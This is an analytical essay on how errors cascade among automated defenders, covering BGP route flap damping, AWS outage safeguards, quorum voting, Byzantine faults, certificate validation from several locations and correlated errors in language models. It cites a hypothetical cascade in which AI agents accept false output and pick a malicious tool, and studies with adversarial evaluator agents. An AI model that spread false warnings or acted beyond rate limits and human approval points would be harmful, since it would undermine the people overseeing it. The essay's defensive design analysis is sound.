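The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which draws on the judgement of more than 100 experts and practitioners, includes cascading failures as one of its ten categories. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) summarises these as failures in which an error or false signal in one agent spreads through connected agents and the damage grows. Their inclusion shows that specialists take the risk seriously, but the list does not count incidents.

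The six agencies describe in more detail a hypothetical cascade within a single system. A small flaw makes a group of agents keep revising their plans and handing tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then fail and produce false output, which others accept. One agent selects a malicious tool, and false information spreads further because the agents trust each other. The first stage closely resembles a retry storm, but the later stages add errors of judgement that an overloaded server would not make. Neither the agencies' guidance nor the Australian Signals Directorate's July statement cites a real cascade between different organisations' AI defenders.

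If a cascade did happen, investigators might have trouble recognising it. The agencies warn that an agent's reasoning can be hard to follow and that its logs may be enormous, repetitive and scattered across several components. If the cascade crossed several companies, each would hold only its own part of the record. Tor's relay operators needed outside help to trace the forged traffic, even though the complaints against them listed the accused addresses.

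## Damping: how it works and how it can prolong a fault

Damping responds to repetition regardless of its cause, so it can limit a cascade before anyone knows what started it. Internet routers have used one form, route flap damping, since the mid-1990s, and researchers have studied it for more than twenty years. It can suppress a persistently unstable route, but it can also keep a working route out of use for up to an hour after a single brief failure.

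Route flap damping dates from the time of the route flap storms. Gray, Mosig and colleagues report in *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* (2020) that operators of core networks designed it with router makers. Pelsser, Maennel and colleagues explain in *Route Flap Damping Made Usable* (2011) that it seemed better to drop traffic to one unstable destination than to let its route changes overload routers and cause failures elsewhere. Operators came to believe that damping had done much to stabilise the internet, although as of 2002 no rigorous study had measured its contribution.

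### How a router penalises an unstable route

A router keeps a separate penalty for each route that a neighbour offers to a block of addresses. Whenever the neighbour withdraws or changes the route, the router adds a fixed amount to the penalty. Once the penalty passes a suppression threshold, the router stops using that route and switches to another if it has one. If it doesn't, it tells its neighbours that it can no longer reach those addresses. The penalty decays with time, and the router uses the route again when the penalty falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the thresholds stops the router from dropping and restoring the route with every small change in the penalty.

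The makers' default settings appear in Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002), in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*:

| Setting | Cisco | Juniper |
|---|---|---|
| Added for a withdrawal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Added when the route returns | 0 | 1,000 |
| Added for a change of attributes, such as the path | 500 | 500 |
| Suppression threshold | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Reuse threshold | 750 | 750 |
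| Half-life of the penalty | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Longest suppression | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

If no further changes arrive, the penalty after a time t is

p(t) = p(0) × 2^(−t/H),

where H is the half-life. A router with a penalty of p therefore has to wait

H × log₂(p/750)

before it uses the route again. With a penalty of 2,500 this is 15 × log₂(3.33), or about 26 minutes. Mosig, Bush and colleagues, in *Revisiting Recommended BGP Route Flap Damping Configurations* (2021), point out that the penalty stays above 2,000 for less than five of those minutes. For the rest of the time the router suppresses a route whose penalty would no longer be high enough to start a suppression.

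Whether a router suppresses a route depends heavily on how closely the changes are spaced. Suppose a neighbour withdraws a route, restores it and withdraws it again, with two minutes between withdrawals. On a Cisco router the penalty rises to 1,000, then 1,912, then 2,743, so at the third withdrawal the router suppresses the route for about 28 minutes. If the withdrawals came 15 minutes apart, the penalty would never reach 2,000, however long the flapping went on. The designers wanted damping to distinguish a route that fails now and then from one that fails constantly.

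### One failure that looks like four

The distinction does not hold because one failure can produce several route changes elsewhere. When a router loses a route, it switches to the best alternative it has stored. That alternative may depend on the same failed link, but BGP does not identify the failed link. The router announces the alternative, soon loses that route too, and tries a longer one. Engineers call this path exploration.

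Mao and colleagues work through an example with five networks, each directly connected to the other four. Network 1 provides the route to a destination. A further network, X, is outside the group and can reach the destination only through network 5. When network 1 withdraws its route, network 5 tries three alternatives before giving up. BGP routers normally wait about 30 seconds between announcements about the same route, but a withdrawal need not wait. With Cisco's settings, X's penalty rises roughly as follows:

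| Time since the first message | What network 5 tells X | Added | Penalty at X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | New path through 2 and 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 30 seconds | New path through 2, 3 and 1 | 500 | 989 |
| 60 seconds | New path through 3, 4, 2 and 1 | 500 | 1,466 |
| Just afterwards | Withdrawal | 1,000 | 2,466 |

The route failed once, but X has counted four changes and suppresses it. If network 1 repairs its link a few minutes later, network 5 gets a working route and announces it to X, but X ignores it. Mao and colleagues put the delay at 15 minutes or more, and the formula gives nearly 26 minutes. Juniper's higher threshold would not prevent this, because the returning route adds 1,000 to the penalty and takes it to almost 3,500. Operators at the time had agreed not to suppress a route before its fourth flap, but that rule would not prevent it either, because X has counted four.

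In their simulations of this group, false suppression occurred only if the repair took between about 30 and 1,600 seconds. The withdrawal and the new announcement merged when the repair was faster than that, and the penalty had decayed by the end of a slower one. The other members of the group never lost the destination, because each had a direct connection to network 1, which had changed its route only twice. The suppression harmed networks outside the group, which learned of the failure only through another network's changing announcements.

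Larger groups have more alternative routes to explore. In the simulations, as the group grew, the time before every outside network had a usable route again rose to an hour. Without damping, this took less than 30 seconds. A destination with many backup routes could therefore be more likely to lose service, although Mao and colleagues found that this did not hold for every network layout.

The simulations simplified the internet by treating each network as one router and ignoring commercial routing policies. But Mao and colleagues reproduced the false suppression on real Cisco and Juniper routers in a test network with a group of four. In 1998, an operator had seen a single withdrawal in Europe, followed by a new announcement, trigger similar suppression in North America.

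### Routers that raise one another's penalties

Path exploration does not fully explain delays of an hour. By the formula, suppressing a route for an hour requires a penalty of 12,000, and reaching that takes a very large number of changes in a short time. Routers are unlikely to produce so many, because they stop passing changes on once they start suppressing the route. In the simulations in *Timer Interaction in Route Flap Damping* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2005), the penalty never came close to 12,000, yet the effects of one failure could last more than an hour.

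Zhang and colleagues found that the cause was routers releasing suppressed routes at different times. Suppose routers X and Y are neighbours and both have suppressed routes to the same destination. X's penalty decays first, so X starts using its route again and announces the change to Y. Nothing has failed since the original fault, but Y treats the announcement as more instability, raises its own penalty and waits longer. When Y releases its route, its announcement can delay routers further away in the same way. The researchers call this secondary charging.

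One simulation used a grid of 100 routers, all with Cisco's settings, in which the link to one destination failed for 60 seconds. Within two minutes the routers had exchanged several hundred messages and begun suppressing the route at about 275 of the 400 possible points. The messages then stopped until 1,574 seconds after the failure, when the first large group of routers released the route and a new wave of messages began. The last message came at 5,147 seconds, nearly 86 minutes after the link failed. One router, seven steps from the destination, would have released the route at about 2,000 seconds if path exploration had been the only problem, but secondary charging kept raising its penalty and delayed the release until after 5,000 seconds.

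This fault was self-sustaining, because the link had worked since the first minute and the protective mechanism itself kept the disturbance going. It died out because the routers gradually released more routes than they newly suppressed. The 86 minutes were not an outage for everyone, since many routers had a usable but longer path for some or all of that time.

Secondary charging can also occur without path exploration. If Y uses stricter settings than X, X will release a route before Y does, even when both received the same messages, and X's announcement can then extend Y's suppression. Separate organisations rarely choose identical settings, so this cause may be hard to avoid.

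Commercial policies reduce the problem because they prevent networks from offering some of the alternative paths. When Zhang and colleagues added common policies to a simulated network of 208 nodes, far fewer routers falsely suppressed the route, but the delay at those that did was still much longer than the designers had intended.

### Why five failures can settle sooner than one

In the same simulations, five failures in quick succession disturbed the network for a shorter time than one did, because the router nearest the unstable link suppresses the route at the third failure. After only one or two failures, its penalty for the route is still too low, so it passes every change on, and distant routers suppress and release the route at different times. Once it suppresses the route, it tells the whole network that the destination is unreachable. Distant routers then have no route to announce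 when their own waiting times end, so they send no updates that would raise penalties at other routers.

Three failures were not quite enough to give the nearest router the longest wait in the network. It released the route at 1,927 seconds, very close to the time the formula predicts, but some distant routers were still suppressing it. The announcement raised their penalties and set off a strong second wave. After five failures, the nearest router did have the longest wait. By the time it announced the route, no other router's suppression could still cause trouble, and the network settled after one small burst of messages.

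The formula gives a wait of about 37 minutes after five failures, less than half the 86 minutes that followed a single failure. This wait is also predictable, because it depends on one router's settings rather than the order in which a hundred routers release their routes. But for most of that time the destination is unreachable from everywhere beyond the nearest router, so a shorter disturbance does not necessarily do less harm.

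### Counting causes instead of messages

Both problems arise because routers penalise every message, including those that result from an earlier failure or from damping itself. Mao and colleagues proposed that routers ignore the steady progression of changes typical of path exploration. This prevented the false suppressions in the layouts they tested. Zhang and colleagues objected that the method would miss some cases of path exploration and did not address secondary charging.

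Zhang and colleagues preferred a root-cause notice, which identifies the link that changed, records whether it went down or came up, and numbers the change. When a link fails for the first time, the router beside it attaches a notice meaning "this link, down, change 1". Any router that changes its route as a result copies the notice into its own announcement. When the link recovers, the next notice is "this link, up, change 2". Each router stores the notices it has recently received from each neighbour and raises the penalty only for a new one.

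In the five-network example, X would receive four messages with the same notice and count them as one failure. It would still read all four and update its routes, because the notice affects only the penalty. Secondary charging would also stop, because a router that releases a suppressed route attaches the old notice, which its neighbours have already counted.

In the 100-router simulation, damping with these notices took almost exactly as long to settle as the formula predicted. It produced slightly more messages than ordinary damping, whose false suppression had blocked some of them. The design relies on routers attaching accurate notices and copying them unchanged, and the simulations did not test what would happen if some routers sent false notices. It also requires a change to BGP's messages. Six years later, Pelsser and colleagues still wrote that a router typically cannot determine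 the root cause of an update.

### Higher thresholds and outdated defaults

Operators took the simpler course of turning damping off. By 2006 routers had become faster, and RIPE, the European network operators' community, advised against damping because the common settings could do more harm than good.

Pelsser and colleagues then investigated whether changing the settings alone would make damping useful again. For a week in 2010 they ran a Cisco router that calculated penalties for live routes without suppressing any. It showed that 3 per cent of the address blocks caused 36 per cent of the messages. The default threshold of 2,000 was far too low to single out these blocks. About 14 per cent of the penalties recorded had reached it, and most of the blocks that did so stayed above it for no more than an hour in the whole week, which suggests that many had failed only once.

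They estimated what other thresholds would have done. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, also known as RFC 7196, turned the results into an internet standard:

| Suppression threshold | Address blocks suppressed during the week | Share of all blocks | Reduction in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43,342 | 13.2% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 11,253 | 3.4% | 26% |
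| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.3% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 720 | 0.2% | 11% |

Raising the suppression threshold from 2,000 to 12,000 spares more than 98 per cent of the blocks that the router would have suppressed and still keeps about a quarter of the reduction in messages. RFC 7196 recommends a threshold of at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 for cautious operators. Blocks that reach the higher threshold stay suppressed for longer, because the reuse threshold remains 750. By the formula, a penalty of 6,000 takes 45 minutes to decay to that level, compared with 21 minutes for a penalty of 2,000.

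The estimates came from one router. Higher thresholds should make secondary charging rarer, because fewer routers would falsely suppress a route. But Pelsser and colleagues did not study how damping routers affect one another.

Mosig and colleagues repeated the analysis with data from June 2020, after the volume of route changes had grown roughly tenfold. They simulated Cisco's and Juniper's damping rules for 25 networks and found that the higher thresholds still worked for both makers and both versions of internet addresses, IPv4 and IPv6. With the old defaults, up to 29 per cent of IPv4 blocks and 37 per cent of IPv6 blocks would have been suppressed at least once in a week by at least one of the networks. Mosig and colleagues favour a threshold of at least 10,000.

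Better settings help only if operators use them. To find out whether they do, Gray and colleagues repeatedly announced and withdrew their own test addresses from seven places around the world for two hours at a time, then stopped and watched how the routes reappeared in public records. If a route came back long after the last announcement should have arrived, some network on the path was probably damping it. They then used a statistical model to compare many paths and work out which network was responsible.

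The researchers found damping in at least 9 per cent of the networks they measured. The true share may be higher, because their method could not detect networks that damped only their customers' routes, or networks hidden behind others that were already damping. In a check against replies from 75 operators, every network they had identified was damping, and they had identified 87 per cent of those that were. About 60 per cent of the damping networks used manufacturers' outdated default settings.

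RFC 7196 had told router makers to keep those defaults to avoid disrupting existing networks. An operator who switched damping on without reading the standard still got the threshold that had caused the trouble. Mosig and colleagues want makers to change the defaults, and suggest warning operators who use the old ones.

Specialists still cite the 2020 measurement. In March 2026, somebody on a mailing list for North American network operators said that almost no one used damping. Randy Bush, who co-authored the measurement, responded with the same figure of about 9 per cent, posting as randy (2026). *Experimental Observations and Analysis of BGP Route Flapping Dynamics*, a more recent paper by Cereceda, But and Branch, still describes route flapping as poorly understood.

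### A short wait between announcements

The 30-second wait between announcements is also a simple form of damping, and it may have done more for the internet's stability. A router that has just announced a route holds back further changes until the wait is over, then sends only the latest state. If the route changes ten times in those 30 seconds, the neighbours receive one announcement. Huston (2026), in *BGP Updates in 2025*, considers the wait the most likely explanation for BGP's modest volume of updates, given how easily routers could flip between equally good paths.

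The wait slows the response to real changes. IPv4 routes take about 50 seconds on average to settle, and a shorter wait might reduce this but would probably produce more messages. In Mao and colleagues' simulations, cutting the wait to five seconds did produce more messages, which raised penalties and prolonged the false suppressions. Huston's explanation is a good one, although he inferred it from the data and did not test it by experiment.

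Unlike route flap damping, the wait never excludes a neighbour. The latest information always gets through, at most about half a minute late, and the router does not have to decide whether a change is suspicious. But the wait does little about a route that flaps every few minutes for weeks, and such routes still exist. In December 2025, fewer than 5 per cent of the unstable IPv4 blocks accounted for half of all updates, and 50 networks originated a third of them.

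A short wait would not stop a self-amplifying cascade of security reports, but it would give people time to intervene. In the branching model with R at 1.2, a cascade takes 38 rounds to reach about 1,000 harmful responses per round. That is 38 seconds if each round lasts one second, or 19 minutes if each lasts 30 seconds.

### Limits, expiry and pauses for AI agents

Operators can damp an AI agent without changing how it judges threats. They can limit how many accounts it may block in an hour, make its blocks expire unless it finds new evidence, or pause it when it acts unusually often. Engineers call an automatic pause a circuit breaker. PointGuard AI sells circuit breakers for agents, and its page *OWASP ASI08* recommends placing one between the part of a system that plans and the part that carries out the plan. Ordinary automation provides better evidence than this supplier's advice.

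One example is the October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an automated system that tests the machines distributing customers' traffic and removes any that fail. During recovery from an earlier fault, AWS brought new machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived. As a result, the system removed healthy machines when they failed a test and returned them when they passed the next one. This flapping put more load on the testing system, which fell behind. The delays triggered another safeguard that took more capacity out of service, leaving some applications with too little.

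Engineers ended the problem by switching off the automatic removal at 9:36 am, which brought the healthy machines back. They switched it on again at 2:09 pm, so for four and a half hours the safeguard could not have responded to a genuine failure. AWS has since said it will add a "velocity control", which limits how much capacity the safeguard can remove. Unlike switching the safeguard off, this would still let it remove a few faulty machines. A company could limit its security agent in the same way, for example by letting it disconnect no more than 2 per cent of customers in an hour without a person's approval.

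Limits also block legitimate work. Earlier in the outage, another AWS system was so overloaded that its tasks expired before it finished them, and it had to start them again. Engineers broke this loop by restricting new work and restarting some machines. The system had recovered by 5:28 a.m., but the restrictions kept affecting customers for hours, and AWS didn't remove the last of them until 1:50 p.m.

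Expiry helps with a different problem, which is that blocks can stay in place after the reason for them has gone. The Tor operators who blocked an unreachable group of relays, for instance, had to remember to lift those blocks themselves. But if every copy of a block starts a new time limit, two companies can keep the block in place indefinitely by copying it from each other, like the two blocklists that renew each other's entries. A copied block should therefore expire when the original does. Secondary charging also suggests that when one agent lifts a block, other agents should not treat the change as a new sign of trouble.

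The effect of damping also depends on which organisation applies it. The simulated network settled most predictably when the router nearest the fault held the changes back, and least predictably when distant routers each made their own decision. By analogy, a company that limits its own agent's outgoing reports may prevent more confusion than a hundred recipients that each apply a different limit. Recipients cannot count on every sender to do this, so they would probably still need limits of their own.

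Damping triggered by repetition will miss some dangerous errors. It could not have protected routers from the damaged message of May 2025, because a single copy was enough to close a session. It could also miss a cascade of security reports in which 20 companies each wrongly report the same supplier once, because no sender repeats itself. A recipient could instead count all the reports about the supplier, but 20 reports might equally mean that 20 companies have independently detected a real attack.

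That ambiguity is the main drawback of damping for security, because real attacks also produce many signals in a short time. An agent limited to 50 blocks an hour would need 12 hours to block 600 attacking machines. An attacker could also use up the limit by triggering harmless alarms before the real attack begins. Damping in routing has a related weakness. RFC 7196 warns that an attacker can fake instability so that other networks suppress a victim's routes, and it says higher thresholds should reduce this risk only slightly.

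A company can reduce the harm a limit causes by sending further cases to a person once the agent reaches it, instead of ignoring them. It can also set a stricter limit on outgoing reports than on local blocks, so that a false alarm is less likely to spread while the company's own defence continues. This would delay some genuine warnings to partners. RFC 7196 suggests a sensible way to choose limits, which is to run the router in a test mode that calculates penalties but suppresses nothing. A company could similarly test different limits on its agent's records from a past attack and count how many correct blocks each would have delayed.

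## Quorum: requiring separate sources to agree

Under a k-of-n quorum rule, a defender acts only when at least k of its n separate sources agree. Unlike damping, a quorum can stop an error that happens only once, such as a single false report about a supplier. It works well only if the sources make mistakes independently, and defenders that share data, software or AI models often make the same mistakes.

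### What agreement gains and what it costs

Suppose five companies compare verdicts, and each wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless addresses. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly j of them are wrong about the same address is

C(5, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(5−j),

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j companies from five. For j = 3 this gives 10 × 0.000125 × 0.9025, or about 0.11 per cent. Adding the much smaller chances for four and five brings the total to 0.12 per cent, so a three-of-five rule removes nearly all the false blocks.

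Now suppose that in a fifth of cases all five companies merely repeat one source, which is also wrong 5 per cent of the time. The rate becomes 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.12%, or about 1.1 per cent, which is some nine times higher. The table also shows the price of agreement, assuming that each company independently detects 80 per cent of real attackers:

| Votes needed to block | Harmless addresses blocked if errors are independent | Harmless addresses blocked if all five copy one source in a fifth of cases | Real attackers blocked |
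|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 19.1% | 99.97% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 99.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 33% |

When sources copy from a shared source, requiring more than three of five to agree prevents almost no additional false blocks and misses many more attackers. The shared source alone causes false blocks in 1 per cent of cases, however many votes the rule requires. This is similar to the minimum risk that Nagaraj and Lee derived for a shared AI model.

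The number of sources required to agree also has to grow with the group. If 20 companies share their reports and each blocks an address once three have flagged it, at least three will flag a harmless address in 7.5 per cent of cases, even if their errors are independent. The rest then have enough reports to block it too. Requiring six reports would cut this to 0.03 per cent. A quorum therefore helps most at the start of a cascade, when there are few false reports. Once the count reaches the threshold, all the companies that were waiting may act at the same time.

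Waiting for votes takes time, and sometimes the votes never come. For example, if an attacker targets only one company, the others may have nothing to detect. Attackers can also exploit the rule. If four of five companies must agree, attackers need to mislead four to get a harmless address blocked, but only two to keep a malicious one from being blocked.

### Agreement when some members lie

A compromised member might tell some companies that an address is malicious and others that it is harmless. Computer scientists call arbitrary misbehaviour of this sort a Byzantine fault. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them may be traitors. They proved that, without signed messages, a group of n members can tolerate f such faults only if

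n ≥ 3f + 1.

Tolerating one fault takes four members, and tolerating two takes seven.

Three members are too few to tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose company A tells B to block an address, but C tells B that A said not to block it. B cannot tell whether A sent conflicting messages or C misreported A's message. With a fourth company, D, the three recipients can each tell the others what A told them and follow the majority of the three versions. If A is honest and D lies, B and C each still have two true versions. If A lied, B, C and D are honest, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same decision. Signatures remove the limit, because C could not alter A's signed message without B noticing.

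The procedure guarantees that the honest members agree, and that they accept an honest sender's message unaltered. But "honest" only means following the procedure, so if A mistakes a supplier for an attacker, the other honest members will all accept the mistake. A vote on the facts can also fail when the case is misleading, as with the obfuscated files for which Zhu and colleagues had to require at least 45 antivirus detections.

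The formula also assumes that somebody can put a limit on f. A group of seven tolerates two faults, but if five of its members run the same AI model, one flaw could cause five faults at once.

### How certificate authorities check from several places

One quorum of this general kind already protects much of the web. A browser recognises a secure website by its certificate, a signed document that ties the site's name to an encryption key. Before issuing one, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, often by asking for a random code to appear on the website and then looking for it there. If a false BGP route diverts that request to an attacker's server, the authority may issue a certificate for somebody else's site. The first known real cases came in 2022, when attackers stole cryptocurrency worth millions of dollars, according to Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues,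 in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*

A false route for the same block of addresses as the real one usually attracts traffic from only part of the internet. A certificate authority that checks from several distant places therefore has a good chance of reaching the real website from at least one of them. A group at Princeton University publicly proposed such checks in 2017, according to a history of the method by Birge-Lee, Cimaszewski and colleagues. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, began using them in February 2020.

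Certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules through a voluntary body, the CA/Browser Forum. In July 2024 its members approved the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024), which made the checks mandatory, with no votes against. The current requirements, in the CA/Browser Forum's *TBR SC100* (2026), phase them in as follows:

| From | Minimum number of remote locations | If too many disagree with the main site |
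|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | The authority may still issue the certificate |
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | The authority must refuse |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | The authority must refuse |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | The authority must refuse |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | The authority must refuse |

One location may disagree with the main site if the authority uses two to five locations, and two may disagree if it uses six or more. The locations must be at least 500 kilometres apart. Since March 2026, those that agree with the main site must also lie in at least two of the regions served by the internet's address registries. Locations may not reuse one another's results or share a cache of domain lookups, because one false entry in the cache could mislead them all.

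The quorum for issuing a certificate permits an action, whereas a quorum of defenders would block one. Requiring near-unanimity makes sense for certificates, because a wrongly refused applicant can try again at once, but a wrongly issued certificate can lead to theft. Defenders have a harder choice, because each missing vote may let a real attacker continue.

### How well the checks resist false routes

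Let's Encrypt first used three remote locations, in Oregon, Ohio and Frankfurt, and required two of them to agree with its main site. Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt* by announcing false routes to their own addresses in 62 arrangements. The main site alone would have stopped 48 per cent of the attacks. The two-of-three rule stopped 67 per cent, and requiring all three would have stopped 94 per cent.

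Geography probably explains much of the gap between the last two figures. Two of the three locations were in the United States, so they could outvote Frankfurt even when only Frankfurt had reached the real website. Cimaszewski and colleagues simulated attacks on about a million of Let's Encrypt's domains by 1,000 possible attackers. For the median domain, 88.6 per cent of attackers failed under the two-of-three rule. Requiring all three locations to agree raised this to 96.5 per cent. Adding two locations at another cloud provider, while still allowing one location to disagree, raised it from 88.6 to 97.5 per cent. Making both changes raised it to 99.3 per cent.

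Using another provider helped because data centres at the same provider tend to connect to the same networks. Two Amazon data centres shared an average of 34 per cent of their neighbouring networks, and two Microsoft data centres shared 78 per cent. An Amazon and a Microsoft data centre shared only 15 per cent. Security companies could calculate similar figures for their data feeds to see how separate the feeds' votes are.

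The best real-world evidence comes from Birge-Lee, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Evaluate MPIC Security using Real-World BGP Announcements*. They launched nearly 1,500 attacks on their own addresses and recorded where requests from 106 cloud locations went. Without route signing, the best single location protected the median target against 53 per cent of attackers. The best sets of locations that met the long-term rules protected it against at least 87 per cent. Let's Encrypt's system, which by then had four remote locations, reached 82 per cent. Cloudflare's had eight, which all had to agree, and reached 97 per cent. The attackers and targets were all at one hosting company, so the figures may differ somewhat for the wider internet.

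They also found that spreading the locations as widely as possible was usually not best. Suppose an authority uses six locations and lets two disagree. If a region contains only two of them, an attacker can ignore that region and fool the other four. If it contains three, the attacker has to fool at least one of them. Many of the best sets therefore had three locations in each of two regions. Defenders that allow some dissent may likewise need several votes from each kind of source, so that an attacker can't ignore any kind.

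These checks do not protect against a false route for a smaller, more specific block of addresses. Routers prefer the more specific route, so it can spread across the whole internet and lead every location to the same false website. All the locations then agree on the wrong answer, and adding more of them does not help. Route signing and monitoring can catch many of these attacks.

Let's Encrypt's rule caused legitimate applicants little trouble. It added very little delay because the locations check at the same time. The remote checks led to temporary refusals for about 1 per cent of certificates a day, and most applicants succeeded on a later attempt. Allowing one location to disagree had roughly halved the refusals. More than half of the disagreements came from problems with domain lookups, often because an applicant's servers had not all updated yet. Others occurred because automated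 protection on the applicant's side misclassified the burst of checks as an attack and blocked them. A quorum of security agents that all query the same suspect server could trigger the same kind of block, and the agents might then treat the lack of a reply as further evidence against the server.

The certificate check is an unusually easy case for a quorum because every location looks for the same code and one authority controls them all. Defenders must judge whether behaviour is malicious, often from incomplete evidence and with voters they do not control. Forged evidence can also reach several voters at once, as happened when someone forged the addresses of Tor relays. A host that waited for complaints from three networks might have received all three and still suspended an innocent relay.

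### How often AI models make the same mistake

Using models from several companies may not provide separate votes, because language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

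More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies. With accuracy held equal, two models from the same company matched only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on the first set, and 7 points more often on the second. So changing supplier would probably help, but much less than a buyer might hope. When one Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8 per cent of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

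A blocking decision has only two outcomes, so two defenders that are both wrong always agree. The more useful measure is how often they are wrong about the same cases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to this by comparing forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, although that figure comes from separate research. If n equally good forecasters have errors correlated at r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

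n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Three models at 0.77 are worth about 1.2, while three people at 0.2 are worth 2.1. Some of the shared error may simply reflect events that nobody could have predicted.

Calculation tasks gave lower figures. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 problems and found correlations of roughly 0.38 to 0.65 between their results. The highest was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which come from companies in different countries. In the example with five companies, copying in a fifth of cases produces a correlation of only 0.2. If the companies copied in half of cases, the correlation would be 0.5, and three of the five would wrongly agree about 2.6 per cent of the time, which is 22 times the rate for independent errors.

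None of these experiments tested models on security alerts, and most of the models are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the link between accuracy and shared errors suggests that the remaining mistakes may overlap even more. Only a test on real alerts, including harmless ones that look suspicious, would show how much protection a particular group of models offers.

### Voting among AI agents

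Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than its best voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models answer legal questions and took the majority answer. The majority was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Weaker models may also have outvoted better ones, and an organisation choosing a model in advance might not pick the best one. Even so, the result is a good reason to compare a quorum with its strongest member before paying for the others.

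At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The vote discarded many of these correct answers, but disagreement could instead be a signal to ask a person. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a defence system built on this idea. One policy looks for threats, another favours caution, and strong disagreement between them helps determine when the system consults a person. On a public set of network traffic, the system wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of harmless cases, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 per cent for three earlier methods. It also restricted which actions could follow which evidence, so the use of disagreement may account for only part of the improvement. Both policies read the same data, so false data could mislead both.

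Agents that have to negotiate an agreement can also fail to reach one. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, running on the fairly small models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, could settle on a number when none had a reason to prefer any particular one. Larger groups agreed more slowly and less often, even when every agent was cooperative. Merely mentioning in the instructions that some agents might be faulty made agreement less likely, and a single disruptive agent made the success rate collapse.

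Under the 1982 theorem, four members can tolerate one fault, but only if the other three follow a suitable procedure exactly. Language models discussing a question in ordinary text may not do so. A safer design would have each agent cast one vote and ordinary software count the votes. The count would then be reliable, though the votes could still be wrong.

Another approach is to score the answers instead of counting them. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), up to nine agents write answers and separate evaluator agents score them. The simulated attacks include evaluators that give top scores to false answers and zero to honest ones. Scoring could help when one careful answer is right and several careless ones are wrong, but the organisation needs enough independent evaluators.

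### Making the votes more separate

The certificate checks show that voters can run identical software and still be useful if they observe different things. Let's Encrypt ran the same check from every location, and the locations were valuable because they reached the website by different routes. Similarly, five copies of one AI model, each reading a different company's logs, might catch a forged report that would fool five different models reading only the report. Using different data protects mainly against this kind of false evidence. All five copies may still be wrong if the model misreads harmless encrypted traffic as an attack, and using different models protects mainly against such errors of judgement.

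A quorum of defenders could therefore set conditions on where votes come from as well as how many it needs. It might require three votes that draw on at least two unrelated models and two companies' own observations. Each member should vote before seeing the others' votes, for the same reason that certificate locations are not allowed to share lookups. Suppliers would have to disclose which models and threat feeds their products use, since two brands may rely on the same model or feed. Many organisations are far from meeting such conditions. Most of the email domains that Li and colleagues studied appeared to rely on a single blocklist.

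Members can check whether their defenders make independent errors by running them on the same past harmless cases and counting how often several wrongly flag the same case. If two defenders each wrongly flag 5 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong in about 0.25 per cent. A joint rate of 2 per cent would mean the second vote adds much less than it seems to. The group should repeat the test after major updates, because two suppliers may move to the same model.

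A company could also require a quorum only for more serious actions. It could block a suspicious address for an hour on its own evidence, but require three separate votes before extending the block or asking a host to suspend the machine. The first response would stay fast, and a mistaken block would expire unless others had found evidence of their own.

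## Provenance: tracing a warning to its source

A quorum can count separate sources only if it can tell which sources are separate. A record of each warning's provenance supplies that information. A recipient can ask four questions about a warning: who sent it, whether anyone altered it on the way, what observation it rests on, and whether it is still valid. Existing mechanisms each answer some of these:

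| Mechanism | Who sent it? | Did anyone alter it? | What observation does it rest on? | Is it still valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on return addresses | Partly | No | No | No |
| Signed records for internet routes | Partly: who may announce or carry a route | Protects the records, not the route message | No | Yes, for the records |
| Fields in STIX, a format for threat data | Yes, but without proof | No | If the author adds a link | If the author adds an end date |
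| Marks on automatic email replies | Only that a program sent it | No | Only that it answers another message | No |
| Signed access tokens for AI agents | Yes, and on whose authority | Protects the token, not the warning | No | Yes, for the authority |

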